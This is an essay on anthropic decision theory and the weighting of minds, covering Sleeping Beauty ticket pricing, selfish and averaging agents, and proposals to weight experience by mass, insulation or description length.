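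Gains can also multiply. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty maximizes the average logarithm of her wealth (the Kelly criterion) to make it grow as fast as possible. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f after heads and by (1 + f)² after tails. The average logarithm, ½ ln(1 − f) + ln(1 + f), is highest when f is ⅓. A Kelly gambler making a single bet at even odds would stake the same fraction if she thought tails had a ⅔ chance, so Beauty again bets like a thirder. The paper finds that she has no reason to change this strategy between Sunday and waking up, and that no Dutch book works against her.

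### Anthropic Decision Theory

In Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory, an agent can choose without finding the right credence. It uses the ordinary probability of each world, its values, and the link between its choice and those of its copies. It asks which choice would best serve its values if every linked copy made it too.

In the original puzzle, Beauty can do this on Sunday and commit her later selves to the result, but in the incubator version there is nobody to make that commitment. Armstrong argues that the people in the rooms should still choose as they would if they were copies of an earlier Beauty, because the way a problem came about shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her those memories for long enough to make her choice. She has no reason to buy them, since they would not help her choose.

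A link is any restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. Armstrong calls a link self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For identical agents, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because they would still make the same choice if they both believed it. An agent that follows the theory accepts self-confirming links with any other agent that would also accept them, and then maximizes expected utility.

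Agents who differ slightly can still make the same choice. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's color enough to value it at an extra 0.05. Below a price of ⅔ they would both buy, and above ⅔ + 0.05 they would both refuse, so they can safely assume that they will choose alike. Between those prices, this assumption could lead a Beauty who liked the color to buy while the other refused, making the assumption false. Without the assumption, neither of them buys.

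Armstrong presents this as a practical theory that lets agents make certain gains, and doesn't claim it is ideal. Agents with different interests would also need a fair way to divide what they gain by cooperating, which the theory doesn't provide. Tomasik arrived at a similar view in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. In 2015 he added an ending in which he calls most of his earlier reasoning partly confused and recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once.

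The price of the ticket now depends on what Beauty values.

| What Beauty values | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, such as the number of paperclips | ⅔ |
| The total welfare of everyone, or of her copies | ⅔ |
| The average welfare of her copies | ½ |
| Her own welfare, identified by physical continuity | ⅔ |
| Her own welfare, identified by psychological continuity | ½ |

An object-counting agent belongs in the first row because it spends its winnings on paperclips, and after tails it has the winnings from two tickets to spend. The second row has the same price, but there the reason is that two people are better off.

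When Beauty averages, her highest price is ½ only if her copies are the only people in the average. If she also cares about n other people and includes them, her highest price becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). That is 4/7 with one other person and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches ⅔ as n grows. One extra copy hardly changes the size of a large population, so two gains raise the average almost twice as much as one.

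Averaging can also make an agent look pessimistic. Suppose event X would save humanity, event Y has nothing to do with our survival, and each has a probability of ½. In total, 200 billion people will live if X happens, and only 100 billion if it doesn't. The agent can choose a coupon that pays 1 if X happens or one that pays 1 if Y happens. The X coupon pays only in the larger population. When the Y coupon pays, there is a ½ chance that the population is the smaller one, where the same payment raises the average twice as much. The Y coupon is therefore worth 1.5 times as much to the agent. The agent considers X and Y equally likely, but an observer who sees it choose the Y coupon might think that it expects extinction.

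Summing leads to extreme bets when the possible numbers of copies differ greatly. In a case adapted from Bostrom, a philosopher knows that the universe is either small, with one copy of him, or large, with a trillion trillion copies. Ordinary evidence favors neither. If he values total welfare, he will bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other calculation with a tiny probability and huge stakes, because all the copies would win or lose together. Armstrong also says a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds. This is true if the philosopher identifies himself by psychological continuity, but by the reasoning behind the table's fourth row, a physically selfish philosopher would accept the extreme odds too.

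### Why selfishness has two prices

Armstrong originally gave selfish agents a single price. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), he argued that a selfish Beauty loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, whatever happens to her copy. An agent that averages over copies has the same payoffs, so he concluded that both should pay up to ½.

The LessWrong user Beluga disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Beluga imagined a gnome in each of the incubator's two rooms before the coin toss. Each gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its room. A human appears in only one room after heads, but in both after tails. The gnomes exist either way, so a gnome that sees a human should raise its credence in tails to ⅔ by ordinary updating. It would then advise a selfish human to pay up to ⅔, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

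Manfred objected that averaging depends on how the copies are distributed among worlds. A second coin toss could put the two tails people in separate worlds, so that each of the three possible people lives alone. An agent that averages within each world would then pay ⅔, because two of the three equally likely inhabited worlds are tails worlds. But a selfish person shouldn't care whether someone she will never meet is in her world or another. Armstrong replied that an averager cares a great deal about who shares its world, and tightened his principle to apply only to problems with the same worlds and the same number of people in each.

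Wei Dai asked what would happen if a selfish Beauty learned that she was in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands, and could pay x for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed heads. Before she knows her room, she averages over the rooms she might be in. Buying is then worth 1 − x to her after heads and −x/2 after tails, because after tails there is an even chance that the buyer is the other person. She therefore plans to pay up to ⅔ if she turns out to be in Room 1. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she would bear the whole loss after tails, so she will pay only up to ½. Armstrong accepted that others could exploit this change unless she committed in advance.

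In another of Wei Dai's examples, a coin is tossed and 99 of 100 strangers hear the true result, while one hears the opposite. You are one of the 100, and you hear "heads". A ticket that pays 1 on heads seems to be worth 0.99 to you. But if you average only over the people who heard "heads", buying at price x gains 1 − x after heads and loses x after tails, so you would pay only ½ and ignore the strong evidence you just received. Armstrong pointed out that averaging over all 100 people gives 0.99. An agent that averages can therefore avoid the mistake, but it has to decide whose gains to average before it receives the evidence.

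By 2017, Armstrong had divided selfish agents into two kinds. Call the two people that the incubator might create Beauty and Snow White. After heads, each has an even chance of being the one who exists. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she is indifferent to what happens if Snow White exists alone. Buying the ticket is worth

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

and she pays up to ⅔, as Beluga's gnome advised. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever exists after heads, because that person is exactly like her. Both heads cases now cost her x, and her price falls to ½.

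Both attitudes seem to count as selfishness, since they agree whenever there is only one of you. Wei Dai's Room 1 example is a point in favor of the physical version. Under the same assumptions, a physically selfish Beauty would plan to pay ½ for the ticket on heads, because she is equally likely to be in Room 1 after heads and after tails. She would still pay ½ after learning her room. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, because agents that could redefine it would have reasons to do so.

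### Manfred's candy bars

In the thread *Weighting the probability of being a mind by the quantity of the matter*, Manfred used the Sleeping Beauty problem to argue against yttrium. He had dismissed robots built to maximize some measure of experience, and wanted an example of behavior that nobody had written into the utility function. He chose an agent that selfishly wants candy bars and whose utility function has no term for copies or experience. In Sleeping Beauty, this agent's best strategy is still to bet as though worlds with more copies of it had more weight. Manfred took this as a sign that something real about subjective experience was involved.

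The ticket calculation suggests a simpler explanation. If the tickets pay in candy bars, Beauty wins two after tails because she buys two tickets. An agent that wants as many bars as possible gives more weight to tails because more bars exist after tails, even if nobody ever tastes them.

The description of the agent also doesn't specify how the agent combines candy bars from different awakenings. In Armstrong's 2011 post, Beauty eats her winnings at once and values the pleasure of remembering them a week later. Because of the drug, she will remember only one awakening, so she should average over awakenings and pay up to ½. The agent gives extra weight to worlds with more copies only if it adds up its candy bars or counts them in the physically selfish way.

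### When copies see the same paperclips

In Sleeping Beauty, the number of winning tickets rises with the number of awakenings, so an agent that counts objects makes the same bets as one that sums experiences. We can make their choices differ by changing who makes the paperclips and who sees them.

A fair coin toss leaves one copy of the agent after heads and two after tails. Before learning the result, every copy chooses between a heads option, which makes h paperclips if the coin landed heads, and a tails option, which makes t paperclips if it landed tails. Each option makes nothing otherwise. After heads, the single copy sees all the paperclips, so each kind of agent values them at h. Because the coin is fair, an agent prefers the tails option whenever it values the result after tails at more than h. The table gives the value after tails for an object-counting agent, an experience-counting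 agent that adds up its copies' experiences, and one that averages them.

| After tails | Paperclips that exist | Experiences, added over copies | Experiences, averaged over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, which both copies see | t | 2t | t |
| Each copy makes a batch and sees only its own | 2t | 2t | t |
| Each copy makes a batch and sees both | 2t | 4t | 2t |

When h = 5, t = 4 and the copies share one batch, the object-counting agent compares 4 with 5 and prefers heads, while the experience-counting agent compares 8 with 5 and prefers tails. With separate batches, both compare 8 with 5 and prefer tails. If each copy sees both batches, both agents still prefer tails, but they disagree if h is raised to 10, because the object-counting agent then compares 8 with 10 and prefers heads, while the experience-counting agent compares 16 with 10 and prefers tails.

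In the middle row, the agent's choice doesn't show whether it counts objects or experiences. Sleeping Beauty has this structure, as does yttrium's case of two computers that each learn only about their own paperclips. yttrium remarked of that case that the experimenters decide how much each computer's choice is worth, which is right for an agent that counts objects. If Beauty could buy only one ticket across her two awakenings after tails, she would have only one ticket's winnings to spend on paperclips, and the most she would pay for a ticket would fall from ⅔ to ½.

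A selfish agent that counts only what it personally sees can choose as in either of the last two columns. With one shared batch, a psychologically selfish agent prefers tails when t is more than h, like the averager. A physically selfish agent has a ¼ chance that the coin lands heads and it is the one who exists, and a ½ chance that the coin lands tails, in which case it is sure to exist. It compares t/2 with h/4, and so prefers tails when 2t is more than h.

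The middle row changes if one of the two copies dies after choosing, just before the paperclips appear. The world still contains 2t paperclips, but the copies' experiences add up to only t. The average experience is t/2 if the dead copy counts as zero, and t if we average only over survivors. When an agent averages only over survivors, a copy's death doesn't lower the average here, and it raises the average if that copy would have seen fewer paperclips than the other. The survival-conditional rule has the same fault when it leaves out outcomes in which the agent dies.

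### Whether a second identical experience adds anything

The entry of 2t for a shared batch assumes that two copies seeing the same paperclips is twice as good as one copy seeing them. Many people doubt this. Roko, who wrote *MWI, copies and probability*, had asked LessWrong users how much they valued extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with. Most thought such copies had little value, whether the copies stayed identical to them or were only statistically similar. A user called Sly valued them at zero.

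Roko replied with a story about a grenade whose detonator depends on a quantum event. In half of the resulting branches it kills Sly instantly, and in the other half it gives him $100. If copies he can't interact with are worthless, the surviving Sly should thank Roko for the money and ask for another grenade. If he says one was enough, but would be grateful again each time Roko threw one, his preferences are inconsistent over time. Roko concluded that many-worlds physics gives us a strong reason to care about our copies.

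Wei Dai summarized three beliefs that many people hold but that can't all be true: extra copies in other quantum branches have value, extra copies elsewhere in space don't, and we should value both kinds in the same way. Someone who stops valuing copies in other branches ends up accepting quantum immortality. Roko chose instead to value the copies in space. A third option is to value the two kinds differently. This would make our values look arbitrary, but Wei Dai thought it might be acceptable if human values are complicated anyway.

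There is a better reason to treat them differently. Branching divides a fixed total weight, and the grenade reduces the weight of the branches that contain Sly from 1 to ½. Deleting a spare copy of him in the next room leaves that weight at 1, because he is still alive in every branch. One commenter, who liked the idea of having clones, pointed out that a person can consistently want to exist in as much of the quantum world as possible without caring how many copies of them any one branch contains. Such a person need not value the spare copy at all.

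Other commenters said that they would be just as angry about a grenade controlled by an ordinary coin, which creates no copies. If so, their anger shows only that they don't want to risk death. Roko also suggested that people might give copies in other branches no value of their own but expect to become them. When asked about a plan to make 1,000 copies of him, wake them and kill them, one commenter objected because he might wake up as one of the copies and realize what was about to happen. He didn't much mind if the copies would die before they realized anything. He cared about what the copies would experience and gave little weight to their number.

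*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* examines a more general position, the Ignore-Copies view. On this view, if a computer has a happy experience, running an exact copy on a second computer adds no happiness, and copying a painful experience adds no pain, because the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined. According to the post, this view is in tension with many worlds. If every possible experience occurs in some branch whatever we do, our choices affect only how much of each there is, so someone who ignores amounts has little basis for choosing.

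Bostrom holds that two brains in the same state have two experiences, but he agrees that physics alone doesn't settle the question. We can know every physical fact about two lumps of matter going through identical processes and still ask whether they produce one experience or two.

If identical experiences count only once, and the two copies and their batches look exactly alike, the experience-counting agent values the three arrangements at t, t and 2t. The averager assigns the same values, but the two agents can disagree in other cases. If only one copy sees a batch, the averager values this at t/2, while the experience-counting agent still values it at t. If each copy sees its own batch, one red and one blue, the averager values this at t, but the experience-counting agent values it at 2t because the two experiences differ.

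This makes the Ignore-Copies view very sensitive to small differences. A visible scratch on one paperclip would make the copies' experiences different and could double their combined value. Giving partial credit for similar experiences could avoid the jump, but would require a measure of similarity. Counting every copy separately avoids this problem, but we would still have to decide when there are two copies, for example if one larger computer did the work of two.

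## Weighting a mind by the matter or computation that runs it

yttrium's argument for weighting minds by matter begins with a computer that someone can cut in half without stopping either half from working. We can count the result as one computer or two, and the choice affects both what a mind should expect to see and which option an experience-counting agent prefers.

### Slicing a circuit in two

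Suppose two computers each run a mind, one seeing a red light and the other a green one. If you know only that you are one of the two minds, it seems you should assign probability ½ to seeing red. Now add a third computer that is always in exactly the same state as the one running the mind that sees red. If every computer counts equally, the probability of seeing red rises to ⅔.

yttrium found a way to get the third computer without adding any matter. Take the circuit that runs the red-seeing mind and cut every part of it lengthwise. A cylindrical resistor becomes two half-cylinders, each with twice the resistance. Each half of a capacitor has half the capacitance. The transistors have the same cross-section all the way through, so a cut parallel to it gives two thinner transistors that still work. With the same supply voltage as before, each half of the circuit has the same voltages and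 half the current. Its timing doesn't change either, because that depends on resistance times capacitance, and 2R × C/2 = RC. Each half therefore runs the same mind as the whole did. yttrium has the cut take place before anyone turns the computer on, so that the answer can't depend on an existing stream of consciousness.

Let P(d) be the probability of seeing red when the halves are a distance d apart. If we count computers, P is ½ when the halves are together and ⅔ when they are far apart, but yttrium could find no natural way for P to change from one value to the other. A sudden jump at, say, one millimeter would be arbitrary, and a gradual rise would be strange, since the halves do the same thing at every distance.

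The problem disappears if each mind's weight is the mass of the matter that computes it:

P(red) = mass running the red mind / (mass running the red mind + mass running the green mind)

If each computer weighs 1 kg, the probability of red is 1/(1 + 1) = ½ before the cut and (½ + ½)/(½ + ½ + 1) = ½ after it. yttrium first suggested weighting by mass or the number of electrons, and later said only that the weight should be an extensive quantity, one that grows in proportion to the size of the system.

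Many quantities pass this test, including electrical power, because each half of the circuit draws half the current at the same voltage. But a 2 kg machine that draws 100 watts gets twice the weight of a 1 kg machine that draws 300 watts if we weight by mass, and a third of the weight if we weight by power. A rule that counts each distinct experience only once also keeps the probability at ½ after the cut. It differs from weighting by mass only when someone adds a third full-sized computer, which raises the probability to ⅔ by mass but leaves it at ½ under this rule. The slicing argument counts against giving every computer equal weight, but we need other reasons to choose mass.

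### The 1 kg and 2 kg machines

In the choice between five paperclips (A) and four (B), suppose that nobody dies and that each machine sees only the paperclips its own choice produces. If experiences are weighted by the machine's mass, which is 1 kg in A and 2 kg in B, the experience-counting agent values A at 5 × 1 = 5 and B at 4 × 2 = 8, so it chooses B. The object-counting agent still chooses A. The experience-counting agent would also choose A if B's machine weighed 1.2 kg, because it prefers B only when B's machine has more than 5/4 the mass of A's.

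These figures are for yttrium's version, in which both machines exist because yttrium wanted to compare what two minds experience. In Manfred's version, a coin toss decides which machine exists, so neither can gain from the other's paperclips. yttrium objected that the coin's probability of ½ then measures how often the experimenters make their offer to each machine, not how much each one experiences.

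Whether the coin changes the agent's choice depends on how the agent combines experiences. The table gives the values of A and B, in that order.

| Agent | A coin decides which machine exists | Both machines exist |
|---|---|---|
| Counts objects | 2.5 or 2: A | 5 or 4: A |
| Adds up experiences, weighted by mass | 2.5 or 4: B | 5 or 8: B |
| Averages the experiences in each world, weighted by mass | 2.5 or 2: A | 1.67 or 2.67: B |

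If the agent adds up experiences, the coin halves both values and doesn't change their order. If it averages them, a machine alone in its world determines the whole average regardless of its mass, so the mass cancels out. Only the averaging agent therefore needs to know whether the machines share a world.

### One bet and one meal

Manfred's fuller reply, *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, describes two flat computers, printed as mirror images of each other and stuck together face to face. They form a single computer of double thickness, which someone can peel apart again. If two thin computers have twice as much experience as one, the thick computer may seem to have twice as much as a thin one too.

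The essay tests this idea with a variation on Sleeping Beauty. A fair coin decides whether a person runs on an ordinary computer or on one that is k times as thick. If experience grows in proportion to thickness, the person should bet as though the thick computer had a probability of k/(k + 1). That is ⅔ for a computer twice as thick and 1000/1001 for one a thousand times as thick. Manfred's answer is ½ in every case. The experimenters offer the thick computer only one bet, whereas two separate computers would receive two.

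Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the thick computer is running. If that computer is a thousand times as thick as the thin one, someone who weights by thickness will buy the ticket for 0.99. In 1,000 trials, that person spends 990 and gets back about 500. A defender could answer that wins on the thick computer count for more than losses on the thin one. At price x, buying is then worth ½ × 1,000(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive for any price below 1000/1001. The defender is consistent, but has to treat the selfish desires of the mind on the thick computer as a thousand times as important as those of the mind on the thin one.

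Manfred found that implausible. Two people in a box, asked how many Chinese meals to order, would want two. A computer of double thickness runs the same program as a thin one, so it orders one meal, as the thin one does, and gives its own interests the same weight against other people's. A programmer could have it measure its thickness with instruments and care more about itself when it is thicker, but could just as easily have it care more about itself at high tide.

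The meal order shows that the thick computer doesn't behave like two people. It also shows that the computer has no more experience than a thin one, but only if a difference in experience has to appear in behavior. The essay assumes this, and concludes that experience, in this sense, comes from how a computer can interact with the world. This gives yttrium's puzzle an answer, because P would change when the experimenters began offering the two halves separate bets, whatever the distance between them. But the experimenters could then reduce the amount of experience by offering fewer bets. Anyone who thinks that pain in two sealed boxes is worse than pain in one, even if nobody ever offers the boxes anything, will look for a physical difference instead.

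### Two identical brains

Bostrom does look for a physical difference. He holds that identical brains have separate experiences, a view he calls Duplication. The rival view, which he calls Unification, resembles the Ignore-Copies view. Under Unification, torture would add no pain as long as an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

Such a copy might well exist. If the universe is infinite and random processes can produce any brain state, every possible human experience already occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any pain, a conclusion Bostrom considers unacceptable.

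Bostrom's second argument is that Unification would stop observations from being evidence in an infinite universe. Radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, faulty measurements will mislead a few observers into seeing 3.1 kelvin, but far more will see 2.7, which is why seeing 2.7 is evidence for 2.7. Under Unification, each distinct experience occurs once, however many brains have it. Seeing 3.1 would then be as common as seeing 2.7, and neither would be evidence of the true temperature.

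Bostrom also thinks Unification is odd in itself. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later.

The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was Zuboff's, in favor of Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, you end up at the other end of the table, but there was no particular moment when you moved. Zuboff inferred that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replied that there are two experiences throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

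The argument from an infinite universe is weaker than it looks, because adding one pain to an infinite number of identical pains doesn't increase their number. Someone who accepts Duplication would therefore need another rule, such as counting only the experiences that the agent's actions can affect. The torture case is more persuasive because it requires only one distant copy.

### When one experience becomes two

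Bostrom also imagines slicing a computer in half, but in stages. He starts with a plane running along the middle of every wire, then inserts a thin insulating sheet there, and finally moves the halves apart. He argues that the second experience appears when the sheet is inserted, and that the distance between the halves doesn't matter. Without the sheet, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the blockage through the lower half, so the two halves still work as one computer. With the sheet in place, each half could process different inputs independently.

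If Bostrom is right, an ordinary 2 kg machine has no more experience than a 1 kg machine running the same program, so the agent that counts experience chooses A. If the manufacturer had run insulation all the way through the 2 kg machine, it would be two computers, and B would be worth 8.

Insulation can also be incomplete, as when engineers insulate one component at a time. A single logic gate is too simple to have an experience, so doubling it adds no experience. Once the insulated stretch is large enough to support part of the experience by itself, that part occurs twice. This version involves no fractional numbers, because each part occurs either once or twice.

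The harder case is a sheet that extends through the whole computer but sometimes lets signals across. Bostrom approaches it by considering a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time. A program that uses 1,000 gate operations would then run without error about once in 23,000 attempts. Does that lucky run produce the experience that a reliable computer would have produced?

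Bostrom considers a series of less and less reliable computers that all happen to produce the right outputs for a program, ending with one whose gates give random outputs. He holds that the reliable computer at the start has the full experience and that the random one has none, because it only imitates the program by chance. He finds it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability would make the whole experience disappear. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, since every part is equally unreliable. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually while its quality stays the same. A system might have 0.85 of a mind, or 0.3 units of a pain that feels exactly like a full unit. There is less pain in the same sense as when one of two identical sufferers disappears.

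One could instead say that even the random computer has the full experience if its gates happen to give the right outputs. No fractions would then be needed, but a chance sequence of events would count as a mind whenever it matched the right pattern. Bostrom mentions a milder alternative, that there is no definite answer to whether the computer runs the program in the intermediate cases. He replies that fractional numbers could make the idea of a mind precise enough to give a definite answer.

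A partly insulated 2 kg machine could therefore have a quantity of experience, q, anywhere between 1 and 2. The experience-counting agent switches to B when q passes 1.25, the same threshold as for mass. In yttrium's example with the colored lights, the probability of red becomes q/(q + 1), which rises smoothly from ½ to ⅔ as the insulation improves. If q is 1.78, a figure Bostrom uses as an illustration, the probability is 0.64.

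Nobody could measure q by introspection, since the experience feels the same at every value. Bostrom uses this against an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If chips couldn't support experience, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade. Chalmers thought both implausible, because someone whose bright red was fading to pink ought to notice, but would go on behaving as before. Bostrom answers that the amount of red experience could fall without the red becoming any paler, so there would be nothing to notice. He concludes only that this argument doesn't show that chips support experience, which leaves open whether they do.

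### Which matter to count

Anyone who weights minds by mass must decide which matter to include. Commenters in yttrium's thread asked whether a 1 kg computer with a 1 kg rock on top was a 2 kg computer. They also asked about a 100 kg computer that used 1 kg to run a sentient program and 99 kg to play Solitaire, and about a computer that broadcast its states to a billion television screens. yttrium replied that neither the rock nor the screens were part of the computation, and agreed that weight was the wrong quantity.

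This reply handles the rock but creates a problem with thick wires. We could slice away half of the 2 kg machine and the rest would still run the program, so if we count only the matter that the computation needs, the machine may count for no more than 1 kg. To keep the weights at 1 and 2, yttrium has to count all the matter that carries the signals, including any the program doesn't need.

One commenter thought that anyone who weights by matter should also weight by the time a computation takes, which would favor slower minds. Suppose the 1 kg machine runs at half the speed of the 2 kg machine. If each program takes one hour on the 2 kg machine and two hours on the 1 kg machine, both computations use 2 kilogram-hours. A is then worth 5 × 2 = 10 and B is worth 4 × 2 = 8, so the experience-counting agent goes back to A. Another comment suggested using the time that the mind itself experiences.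 Running slowly then adds no weight, and the agent chooses B again.

### Counting bits instead of kilograms

Another commenter suggested weighting a mind according to the number of bits needed to locate it in the universe. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each extra bit halves the weight, so a mind that takes b bits to locate has a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. If a 2 kg computer takes b bits, each of its 1 kg halves takes one more, to specify which half it is. Together the halves have a weight of 2 × 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵇ, so slicing the circuit doesn't change the total weight.

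Wei Dai had proposed a more general formula in the 1990s, although he later rejected the approach. It uses two computer programs, one that generates a whole universe and another that picks out a particular experience within it. If their lengths are n and m bits, the universe contributes a weight of

2^−(n+m)

to the experience. If several universes contain the experience, their contributions add up.

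An old objection to the idea that computers can have minds is that one could find a pattern matching any computation in the vibrations of a crystal, by choosing which atoms to look at. Under the formula, the crystal would contribute almost no weight, because the instructions for choosing the atoms would have to contain the entire pattern, making m enormous. A brain takes far fewer bits, because the program only has to find it and read off what it is doing.

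Larger and slower minds are easier to find, so they tend to have more weight. If all else is equal, moving a mind from a 2 kg computer to a 2 g one adds about 10 bits and divides its weight by about 1,000. To an experience-counting agent that uses this weight, the move is as bad as a 99.9% chance of removing the mind, although the mind would feel no different afterward. An object-counting agent would care only whether the smaller computer could make as many paperclips.

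The main difficulty is that the number of bits depends on the language the programs are written in. In the thread, one participant pointed out that the simplest directions might be a set of coordinates, which could make a smaller object easier to describe. If the directions had to list all of a computer's parts, a larger computer could take more bits. For the two machines, a ratio of 5/4 is only about a third of a bit, so a minor change in the language could reverse the agent's choice.

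The weight can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the mind. Suppose identical people live in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to find one of them is to write the room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and Room 8 takes four, so the person in Room 1 has eight times the weight of the person in Room 8. It is hard to see why either of them should believe this, or why anyone else should care eight times as much about the person in Room 1.

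### Brains and simulated brains

*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) uses description length to compare minds that function alike but run on different hardware. In its thought experiment, a scientist scans a philosopher's brain and runs a simulation of it in a simulated copy of the same room, which has a red door and a blue door. The two philosophers talk by video, and neither can tell which of them is the original. A philosopher who leaves by the red door receives a large sum of money if he is the original and is tortured to death if he is simulated. The blue door leaves the original poor and ends the simulation painlessly. The money isn't worth the torture, so the philosopher needs to know how likely he is to be simulated.

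Leuenberger estimates the length of the shortest program that would produce the philosopher's experience. The program has four parts, which compute the universe, find the mind in it, translate the physical events there into the mind's computations, and derive the experience from those computations. The important difference is in the translation, which is simpler for a brain because its electrical activity is already close to the computation that matters. In the simulation, the program must also identify which currents represent which virtual neurons, beneath many layers of software. If this takes δ more bits, the odds that the philosopher is the original are 2^δ to 1. An extra 20 bits would make them about a million to one, and Leuenberger expects complicated software to need far more, so the philosopher takes the red door.

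Leuenberger interprets these odds as a ratio between quantities of consciousness, so a detailed digital simulation of a brain would be many orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain. A mind on hardware built to resemble neurons might be more conscious than a brain. If the 1 kg machine resembled a brain and the 2 kg machine ran layered software that took 20 extra bits to describe, weighting by description length would favor A by more than a million to one, whereas weighting by mass favors B.

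The step from odds to quantities of consciousness is the weakest part of the argument. Leuenberger points out that if a thousand people are in one place and ten are in another, you are a hundred times more likely to be in the first place, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. Those odds come from the number of people, but the philosopher's odds come from the length of a program, and we would need some other reason to think that a longer program means less consciousness. The simulated philosopher reasons the same way, so he takes the red door too and is tortured. Leuenberger's advice is good for both of them only if that torture contains almost no experience.

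He admits that nobody can calculate these weights accurately yet. That would require a final theory of physics, a mathematical description of experience and a full account of how the brain works.

### Copies that merge again

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a problem that arises if more computers mean more experience. A mind running on a computer buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If it wins, its computer makes a trillion copies of it, runs them for ten seconds while they enjoy the news, and then merges them into one. If it loses, nothing unusual happens. During those ten seconds, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 and losing has a weight of about 1, so the mind should expect with 99.9% probability to find that it has won.

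Suppose the prize is one paperclip, which all the copies see. The ticket adds a billionth of a paperclip to existing value. If every copy counts equally, the ticket adds 1,000 to experienced value. An agent that counts experiences would therefore do better to buy computers that look at paperclips than to make more paperclips.

The merger makes the probabilities inconsistent. Once merged, the winner runs on one computer again, and its weight returns to a billionth. When Yudkowsky described the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that the mind should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But a mind that has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so by the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of having won can't be lower at fifteen seconds than at five.

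Weighting by mass removes this inconsistency if the copies merge by joining their hardware into one very thick computer, because the winner's weight then stays the same. The mind can still raise its chance of finding that it has won, because starting up a trillion computers multiplies the weight by a trillion. It can't do this by slicing up existing hardware, which leaves the weight unchanged. Quantum branches divide up a fixed weight, and Yudkowsky notes that their total stays the same if they merge. He could not see how a similar rule would work for computers, since people can add processors to a mind or remove them.

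Refusing to count identical copies may not help either. The computer could show each copy a slightly different scene, so that the winner had a trillion different experiences, and then have the copies forget the differences before they merged.

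## Placing the weight in the probability or in the utility

A mind's weight can go into the agent's probabilities, so that the agent expects to be the heavier mind, or into the agent's utilities, so that the agent cares more about what the heavier mind experiences. Manfred's main objection to yttrium was that caring more about a mind's experiences is no evidence that one is more likely to be that mind.

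### Robots that care about their mass

In the thread *Weighting the probability of being a mind by the quantity of the matter*, Manfred imagines some robots designed to maximize experience weighted by their mass, and others designed to maximize it weighted by their mass squared. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot runs on a 1 kg or a 2 kg machine, and the robot must choose between getting 3 paperclips if it is on the light machine and getting 1 if it is on the heavy one. The mass robot compares ½ × 1 × 3 = 1.5 with ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and chooses the first offer. The mass-squared robot compares 1.5 with ½ × 4 × 1 = 2 and chooses the second. Both robots give each machine a probability of ½, so their disagreement comes entirely from their utility functions and is not evidence about how likely anyone is to be the mind on the heavy machine.

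Another commenter replied that the builders could leave out mass and tell the machine to care about how many systems exist. The builders would still have to decide what counts as one system, but that decision concerns what the machine values, so it doesn't affect Manfred's point about probability.

A better defense of yttrium is that the original question was about expectations, not values. Two minds are about to see a red or a green light, and each wonders which it will be. Neither has a choice to make, so a weight can enter only as a probability. A commenter who had been discussing right actions with Manfred noticed this and asked Manfred whether he thought the question about expectations made no sense. In the comments, yttrium also kept returning to the relative probability of having each computer's experiences.

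Manfred wanted to reduce subjective experience to some kind of behavior that nobody had to write into the utility function by hand. This requires behavior that reveals an agent's probabilities separately from its values, but choices between bets generally don't reveal the two separately.

### One set of choices, many probabilities

Let s be a state of the world, such as which machine the agent is on. Let p(s) be its probability and u(s,x) the utility of getting x in that state. For any other probabilities q(s) that are zero only where p(s) is zero,

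p(s) × u(s,x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s,x)

The right-hand side equals the left, but we can read q(s) as the probability and the rest as the utility. Every option keeps its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. The table shows this for the mass robot and the original offer of 5 paperclips on the light machine (A) or 4 on the heavy one (B).

| Probability of the 1 kg and 2 kg machines | Utility of a paperclip on each | Value of A | Value of B |
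|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| ⅓ and ⅔ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.625 and 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The top row is Manfred's description, in which the robot has ordinary probabilities and an unusual concern for mass. The middle row is closer to yttrium's idea, because the robot values all paperclips equally but expects to be on the heavy machine. In the bottom row, the robot is fairly sure it is on the light machine but cares eight times as much about paperclips on the heavy one. We could not tell which description is right from the robot's choices between bets on the two machines.

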